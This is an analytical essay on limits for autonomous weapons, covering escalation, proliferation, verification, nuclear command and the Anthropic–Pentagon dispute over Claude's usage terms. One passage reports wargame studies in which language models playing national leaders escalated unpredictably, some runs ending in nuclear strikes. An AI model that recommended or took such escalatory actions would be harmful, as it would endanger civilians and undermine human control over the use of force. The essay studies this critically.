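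Kokhanovskyy says Ukraine has let drones kill people without human approval. In a single test near Bakhmut in 2024, ten quadcopters instructed to destroy everything they encountered reportedly killed two Russian soldiers (Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026)). Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, and Kokhanovskyy wants them changed. In August, Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still treated the killings as unconfirmed.

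### Machines reacting to machines

Suppose two rival navies patrol a strait with uncrewed boats that return fire when attacked. One boat misidentifies a signal flare as a missile and fires. The other side's boats fire back within two seconds, nearby boats join in, and 20 are sinking before either defence minister can intervene. Neither government decided to start a battle, although each boat followed its instructions.

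Stock markets had a similar problem on 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped push American share prices down by about 9 per cent before they largely recovered, all within about half an hour. An exchange can pause trading when that happens, but two hostile navies have nobody to pause a clash between them unless they have agreed on a procedure beforehand.

Better target recognition would make a mistaken first shot less likely, but navies might then send more autonomous boats and give them more freedom to fire. Requiring the boats to withdraw after one exchange of fire, until a person clears them to continue, would limit the damage regardless of the error rate, but it would give an advantage to a side that ignored the rule.

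*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a wargame run by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which people played out a future crisis in East Asia where autonomous systems were common. The speed of these systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. The researchers also concluded that machines might be worse than people at understanding signals, particularly attempts to calm a crisis. But the game used a single scenario with invented weapons, so it shows how such escalation could happen, not how likely it is.

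Researchers have since run crisis games with language models as the players, so the games can be repeated. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models in three starting situations, with eight copies of a model playing eight countries for 14 simulated days. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, even when the game began without a conflict, and a few runs ended in nuclear attacks. The model without safety training was the most extreme.

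That study had no human players. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared 214 national security experts with simulated teams of language models in the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups broadly agreed but differed significantly on particular actions. The models' choices also depended on which model the researchers used and how they instructed it.

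In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 simulated nuclear crises against one another. No model surrendered. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games, but all-out nuclear war was rare.

The 95 per cent figure is not an estimate of what would happen in a real crisis, because Payne's game offered a ladder of nuclear options and described very high stakes, and the models had nothing to lose. Companies have since released newer models. All three experiments tested models as national leaders or their advisers, so they provide little evidence about recognition software in a munition. They are more relevant to a headquarters that asks a model how to respond to an attack. Their most useful finding is how much the choices vary with the model and its instructions,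 because a government could not assume that a model that did not escalate in one exercise would act the same way in the next.

### A lower threshold for force

Leaders may use force more readily when they don't have to risk their own soldiers. After Iran shot down an American F-15E on 2 April 2026, the United States used 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel to rescue its crew of two, according to CSIS. If the aircraft had been uncrewed, nobody would have needed rescuing, and sending it would have been an easier decision.

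But losing a machine may provoke less retaliation. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022), players also responded less aggressively to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft.

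Uncrewed weapons might therefore cause more small clashes while making each one less likely to grow. The evidence for this mostly concerns drones with remote pilots. Autonomy adds to the temptation to use force by reducing the number of people needed, and greater accuracy would increase it further if leaders expected fewer civilian deaths. Limiting how long a munition may search does not reduce this temptation, so the decision to go to war needs its own check, such as a vote in parliament.

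### Cheap parts and few people

Armed groups can buy many of the parts for these weapons. The first Molniya drones reportedly cost about $300 each. Some Russian drones that can find, select and strike targets on their own use a computer costing about $100, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. The V2U drone reportedly runs YOLOv5, a recognition program that anyone can download. Export controls have not kept such components from Russia, since more than half of the AI-related parts that CSIS identified in Russian drones came from companies headquartered in the United States.

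An armed group would still need explosives, people who can assemble and program the drones, and images to train the software. But Unal and Richard note that such groups may accept much lower accuracy and reliability than armies do. A group that wants to terrorise a market doesn't need software that can tell soldiers from civilians. Islamic State dropped grenades from commercial drones during the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017. There is little public evidence of armed groups using drones that choose their own targets, so for now the argument rests mainly on the falling cost of the parts.

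Tighter limits on how armies use these weapons would do little to stop their spread. Limits on making and selling them might do more, because mass production leaves behind stockpiles, copied software and experienced engineers. Small drones built from civilian parts would be hard to control, but governments could still guard finished weapons, military training data and explosives.

Autonomy also reduces the number of people needed to kill on a large scale. At three to six people per drone, flying 10,000 armed drones at once would take 30,000 to 60,000 people. If the drones needed no pilots, a much smaller group could prepare them over several months and launch them together. A government planning a massacre would need to recruit fewer people, so there would be fewer who might refuse or warn the victims.

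Jones therefore argues that small, cheap autonomous weapons could be a new kind of weapon of mass destruction. The mechanism is plausible, but Jones gives no data on how such an attack would work. The attackers would have to store and launch thousands of drones unnoticed, and nets, walls and interceptors would stop some. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, but it has an army to supply and launch them. Even so, an attack in which 1,000 drones each killed one person would be one of the worst terrorist attacks in history. More accurate software would make such an attack deadlier, so with respect to this risk, better AI strengthens the case for limits, especially on how many weapons one person can launch.

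### Whether restraint loses

The usual objection to any proposed limit is that a rival will ignore it. Bondar and Mande write that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from each use of its autonomous drones while the United States deliberates. They recommend that the American military experiment on its own training ranges, where it controls the conditions. An army could follow that advice and still keep tight limits on autonomous weapons in combat.

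History partly supports the fear. Before the Second World War, the major naval powers agreed that submarines must not sink merchant ships before bringing their crews to safety. A submarine that surfaced to do this could easily be sunk itself, and the rule collapsed. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Yet Britain and Germany, which both had large stocks of poison gas, never used it against each other's troops in that war. Gas offered a limited advantage, and each side expected retaliation.

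Limits seem to last longer when countries give up little by obeying them and both sides would lose if the limits broke down. Suppose two rivals each value a month of mutual restraint at 3 points, a month without any restraint at 2, and a month of cheating while the other complies at 4. Compared with mutual restraint, a country that cheats gains 1 point a month until its rival finds out and abandons the limit too, then loses 1 point a month after that. Over five years, cheating leaves the country better off only if it stays secret for more than 30 months.

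This supports the case for mutual limits, but only if the countries care about the later months, and an army that expects to lose the war in eight weeks has little reason to. The example also assumes that breaking the limit brings a military advantage. The Azov corps says it is cutting Russian supply lines up to 250 km away while an operator makes the final decision, so keeping the operator has not obviously weakened it much. But the corps uses Starlink satellites, among other links, and an army without reliable communications would lose more effectiveness by waiting for an operator's decision.

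### Checking that a rival complies

Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't see from the outside whether a drone waits for an operator's approval. A Hornet drone that needs approval and one that doesn't may differ only in a setting. Few countries would let inspectors read the software, and one that did could install another version the next day.

Physical evidence can show whether some limits were followed. The V2U wrecks showed that no operator could have been in contact, so a rule requiring a working link could be partly checked after an attack. Finding a modem would prove much less, because it wouldn't show that anybody had used it. Inspectors could also check physical limits such as fuel capacity, warhead size, the number of launchers and whether a weapon carries more than one munition.

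States would need records to check that a human had approved each attack. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann propose that the weapon system record the sensor data and the operator's command for each attack. The army would keep the record secret but publish a short code computed from it. If investigators later asked about an attack, the army would show them the record. They could then check that it still produced the same code, since any change to the record would produce a different one.

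The method would reveal records altered after an attack but not records invented at the time, and a state could leave some attacks out. Investigators could compare the published codes with wrecks and craters to find omitted attacks, but the side that controls the battlefield may refuse them access. The states negotiating in Geneva in 2027 and 2028 could start with less intrusive steps, such as notifying each other of exercises or setting up a direct line for incidents between uncrewed vessels. Unal and Richard suggest that similar arrangements from earlier disarmament agreements could reduce misunderstandings about military AI.

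Jones argues that a treaty can help even without enforcement, and cites the Biological Weapons Convention. That treaty did help make germ weapons disreputable, but the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining it. A government worried about a rival's drones would fear the same kind of cheating.

### Keeping AI out of the nuclear decision

The most widely supported limit is that AI must not decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France committed in 2022 to keeping humans in control of that decision, and President Biden and President Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control it. Russia had made no equally clear pledge by then. The Senate's draft defence bill would put the American rule into law.

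Countries can accept this limit more easily than most other limits because they give up little by doing so. A state with missiles on hidden submarines can still retaliate hours after an attack, so it gains almost nothing by letting a machine save a few minutes. Leaders also do not want to hand over their most important power. A rival that cheated would frighten other states but gain little advantage, so the promise is easier to keep without inspections.

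A single error could also do too much harm for a good average record to justify the risk. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles. Better software might well avoid that mistake, but there have been no nuclear wars to test it on, so nobody could show that it would handle the next strange signal correctly.

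The rule still allows AI to detect a launch, estimate where the missiles are heading and summarise the options for a president who has perhaps ten minutes to choose. If all of that information comes from one system and that system is wrong, a human decision offers little protection. A stricter rule would require warning from at least two independent kinds of sensor, and people who can examine the original data before anyone alerts the president.

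## Should the limits move as AI improves?

The promise to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions has no expiry date and doesn't depend on test results. Other limits could change as AI improves. Governments can leave the matter to existing law, review their limits on fixed dates, tie them to proven reliability, or prohibit some uses no matter how good AI becomes.

Suppose engineers make a munition's recognition software ten times more accurate, cutting its false-positive rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. The answers differ a good deal:

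| Approach | What changes | Who decides | How to undo a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law only | Some attacks that were too uncertain become lawful at once | The commander, for each attack | Commanders stop once they learn of the errors |
| Scheduled review | Nothing until the next review | The officials who run the review | The officials narrow the limit at the next review, or sooner |
| Proven reliability | The limit widens if the weapon passes a test set in advance | Whoever sets the test, and the testers | The limit shrinks again if errors exceed a set number |
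| Fixed prohibition | Nothing | The states that agreed to the ban | If the ban was the mistake, states amend the treaty or leave it |

### Leaving it to existing law

If states rely on existing law alone, as Russia and, less bluntly, the United States prefer, what is permitted can change even when the rules don't. In the earlier example of a district with 20 tanks among 2,000 vehicles, an attack based on the old software's alerts failed Norway's more-likely-than-not test. With the better software, 91 per cent of the alerts are correct, so the attack would pass, though it might still fall short of the "reasonable certainty" that France and Spain require.

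The law can also become more demanding as weapons improve. Attackers have to choose weapons that limit civilian harm where feasible, so an army with plenty of better munitions may struggle to justify using older ones near a village. A fixed cap on the hours a weapon can operate or the square kilometres it can cover wouldn't become stricter in this way.

Commanders need to know the new software's error rate where they are fighting, and someone has to correct them when their estimate is wrong. Armies investigate their own attacks and keep most of the evidence secret, so if the software makes a rare but serious mistake, other commanders may not hear of it for months.

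### Reviewing limits on fixed dates

President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 ordered yearly reviews of Directive 3000.09. A fixed schedule stops officials from leaving an outdated rule in place through neglect. At a review, they might widen the area a weapon may search because recognition has improved, or shrink it because an enemy has learned to fool the software.

Annual reviews don't suit frequently updated software very well, though. If engineers update the software every month, officials may study test results from the third version while troops use the twelfth. If a fault appears just after a review, officials might not respond for almost a year unless someone has the power to narrow the limit sooner.

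States tried a temporary limit on a new technology in 1899, when a peace conference in The Hague considered banning the dropping of explosives from balloons. An American delegate, Captain William Crozier, opposed a permanent ban. He argued that future balloons might be accurate enough to strike at decisive points and shorten battles, which would reduce suffering. The conference agreed to a five-year ban.

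A 1907 conference renewed the ban until the end of the next peace conference, but Germany, France and Russia didn't join, and war broke out before the next conference met. By 1915 German airships were bombing London. A review can't do much if governments don't hold it. The Pentagon had a deadline of September 2026 and passed it without making a text public.

### Tying limits to proven reliability

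Airlines have worked under limits of this kind for decades. American regulators long kept twin-engined airliners within 60 minutes of an airport in case an engine failed. In 1985 they began allowing 120 minutes for aircraft whose engines had a good enough record, and in 1988 they raised the limit to 180. An airline can lose the longer limit if its engines fail too often.

An army could treat a munition's search area or flight time the same way. Officials would set the required error rate before testing began, and would widen the limit only if independent testers found that the weapon met that rate. But an army may never learn that it has hit the wrong truck, whereas airlines report nearly every engine failure.

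Suppose a drone with several missiles searches for half an hour on each mission and meets 50 civilian vehicles an hour. Over 40 missions, it should make about one wrongful attack if the false-positive rate has fallen to 1 in 1,000, but about ten if the tests were misleading and the rate is still 1 in 100.

A rule could restore the old limit after three wrongful attacks in 40 missions. It would restore the limit for the bad drone more than 99 per cent of the time, typically after about 12 missions. It would wrongly do the same for the good drone about 8 per cent of the time, which seems acceptable.

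If investigators discover only one wrongful attack in ten, because the rest happen behind enemy lines, the bad drone will appear to make one mistake in 40 missions. Officials expect that rate from the good drone, so by applying the rule they would catch the bad one only about 8 per cent of the time. A limit tied to reliability therefore depends on investigating attacks as much as on testing weapons.

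### Anthropic's refusal

The most prominent dispute over such a limit in 2026 involved a supplier, Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the resulting lawsuit. While those terms applied, the Pentagon granted Anthropic a top secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

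In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. From December to March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract terms with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

Amodei justified the restriction on weapons by saying that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. He wrote that the company based its proposals on its knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and was not questioning the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. On 26 February he said publicly that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do".

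Taken literally, this means the restriction should end once the models are good enough, but "today's technology" sets no measurable standard for that. Anthropic also said that dropping limits it considered essential would contradict its "deeply held values", so the Pentagon had some reason to doubt that a good test result would be enough for Anthropic to lift the restriction.

The restriction was stricter than American policy, because Directive 3000.09 lets senior officials approve autonomous weapons. It was also only a promise in a contract. The Northern District of California found that Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce its terms.

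### The Pentagon's case against a supplier's veto

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The clause applies the existing-law approach to suppliers, so a company may not forbid a use that the law permits.

The government presented the dispute as a question of who decides. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) argues that a company may turn down the government's business but can't become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". It believes the people who set the terms of war should be accountable to voters.

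The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, also said in February that it did not want to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. That may be less of a concession than it sounds, because human involvement could mean only choosing the search area and target type before launch.

Michael's concerns were more practical. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its restrictions. If so, an officer in the middle of an operation might have to wait for the company to respond. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage terms.

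Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports in the court record linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Before the Pentagon acted, Amodei had told it that the company had no objection to that use. The government also worried about undisclosed guardrails inside the models, according to Lawfare.

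The government is right that a company shouldn't choose which lawful operations an army carries out. But a manufacturer often knows best how its product fails. Aircraft makers specify maximum speeds, and few people would call that a veto over the air force, partly because the air force can examine the evidence and accept the risk of exceeding them. An agreed test of Claude in the disputed role would have given both sides evidence, so they would not have had to rely only on trusting each other.

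### The ban on Anthropic

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which can exclude a company from defence contracts. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The court later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

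More than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began dropping Anthropic within days.

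The formal notices reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Michael wrote to Amodei about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here". The Pentagon nevertheless ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. By September it was ready to move all its classified AI work to other systems by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

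### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had applied the label under two laws (Anthropic appeal brief, 2026). On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic didn't fit the first law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary.

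Lin relied partly on undisputed evidence that Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model once the military has it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, so the ruling doesn't oblige it to accept Anthropic's terms.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other label by two votes to one. That label rested on a 2018 law with a broader definition of risk. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that this definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the military can't use old versions forever.

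Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

The two rulings can both stand because the laws differ. Lin emphasised that a model does not change after delivery, while the appeals court emphasised that the next one may behave differently, and both are right. The Pentagon already tests each new version before using it, which could reduce the risk the appeals court raised.

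On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

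In both cases, the judges had to decide what the government may do to a supplier that refuses its terms, not whether Claude is reliable enough to direct a weapon.

### Other suppliers and the weakness of private limits

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reported that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the ban. In an internal memo later published in the press, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in that deal as "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor, so the remark is weak evidence of what OpenAI had agreed to.

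Outsiders have trouble comparing the companies' terms. The Intercept had to sue for records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting their rival Anthropic against the Pentagon (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, D.C. Circuit, 2026).

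If a model becomes ten times more accurate, a supplier that sets its own limits can decide by itself whether to relax them. If it does, it has little power to reverse that decision, because it can't recall or alter the models it has already delivered. If it keeps a limit that the customer dislikes, the customer can switch to another supplier.

Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. If the appeals court's ruling stands, other suppliers will have less reason to refuse such demands. A supplier's refusal can draw attention to a problem and delay a customer that depends on its product, but a lasting limit on autonomous weapons needs a law or a treaty.

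### Fixed prohibitions and two precedents

People who want fixed prohibitions think some uses of autonomous weapons are wrong however well the machines perform, or too dangerous to leave to later governments. They want states to agree on a ban before armies depend on the weapons. Two older treaties show that early bans can work, at least when they are narrow.

In the 1860s the Russian army developed a bullet that exploded on contact, to blow up ammunition wagons. A later version exploded even when it hit something soft, such as a person. Russia proposed that nobody use it, and in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 a group of mostly European states gave up explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. An ordinary bullet already put a soldier out of action, so the explosion only added suffering, and this reason for the ban still applied as rifles became more accurate.

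The 400-gram limit did not last. In the First World War, air forces used small explosive and incendiary rounds against airships and aircraft, and states came to accept this, but the ban on using bullets that explode inside a person survived. The declaration's parties had agreed to consider new proposals in view of "future improvements which science may effect". States can therefore adjust the details of a prohibition while keeping its purpose.

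The 1995 ban on blinding lasers is a closer parallel in one respect, because lasers, like AI, have many uses. States banned only laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. Armies kept their laser rangefinders and target markers, although these can damage eyes. A ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons could similarly let armies use the same recognition software against missiles and tanks.

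But better recognition software might help autonomous weapons spare some people, whereas improving a blinding laser makes it blind more. Doctors can examine a burnt retina, but investigators may be unable to tell from a drone's wreck whether a person or the drone's software chose the target. Armies also gave up little when they renounced blinding lasers, and the number of drones that Ukraine and Russia use suggests that armies would lose much more by giving up autonomy.

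The precedents therefore support a ban on one use, such as attacking people, better than a ban on autonomy as a whole. The balloon declaration is the more worrying comparison for a broad ban, because aircraft, like autonomy, turned out to be useful for almost everything an army does.

### Whether movable limits only loosen

One objection to movable limits is that they will only ever loosen. A manufacturer profits from showing that its weapon is ready for looser limits, but nobody profits from showing that it isn't. There is also a record of successful missions but not of the wrongful attacks that a limit prevented. Once officials loosen a limit, the army buys munitions and trains crews to take advantage of the change, so restoring the old limit becomes expensive.

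Small increases can also add up to a limit that nobody would have approved at the start. If officials double a half-hour search limit at four yearly reviews in a row, the limit reaches eight hours, even though each change might look modest.

Limits on weapons have been both loosened and tightened in the past. The 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09 loosened some rules and tightened others. States strengthened their rules on landmines in 1996, and many of them banned anti-personnel mines a year later. States can also leave a fixed ban, as Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland did when they left the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia. But they had to announce their withdrawal and wait six months, whereas a defence ministry can change an internal rule without telling anyone.

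Governments could counter the pressure by making every wider limit temporary. For example, the longer search time might lapse after a year unless independent testers confirmed the error rate with new evidence. If officials missed a review or cut the testers' budget, the limit would shrink by default.

### Whether fixed limits cost lives

The opposite objection is that a fixed ban could forbid weapons that would spare civilians. Crozier made this argument about balloons in 1899, and Arkin's prediction that robots will follow the law better than soldiers do raises the same concern.

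Supporters of a ban can ask for proof from realistic tests that a weapon would save lives. If the evidence is good, and a weapon that needs human approval wouldn't do as well, those who still want a ban have to say openly, as Heyns does, that they would accept the extra deaths. The history of aerial bombing is also a reason to be cautious about Crozier's argument, because bombing became very accurate only after it had killed hundreds of thousands of civilians in the Second World War.

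A mistaken ban could be hard to correct, because under the Convention's consensus rule a single state could block an amendment to relax it. The drafters could help by stating in the treaty the reason for each prohibition. If they banned a weapon because its sensors couldn't recognise surrender, later governments would know to test whether newer sensors could. Test results would not be grounds for reopening a ban adopted on the principle that no machine should choose whom to kill.
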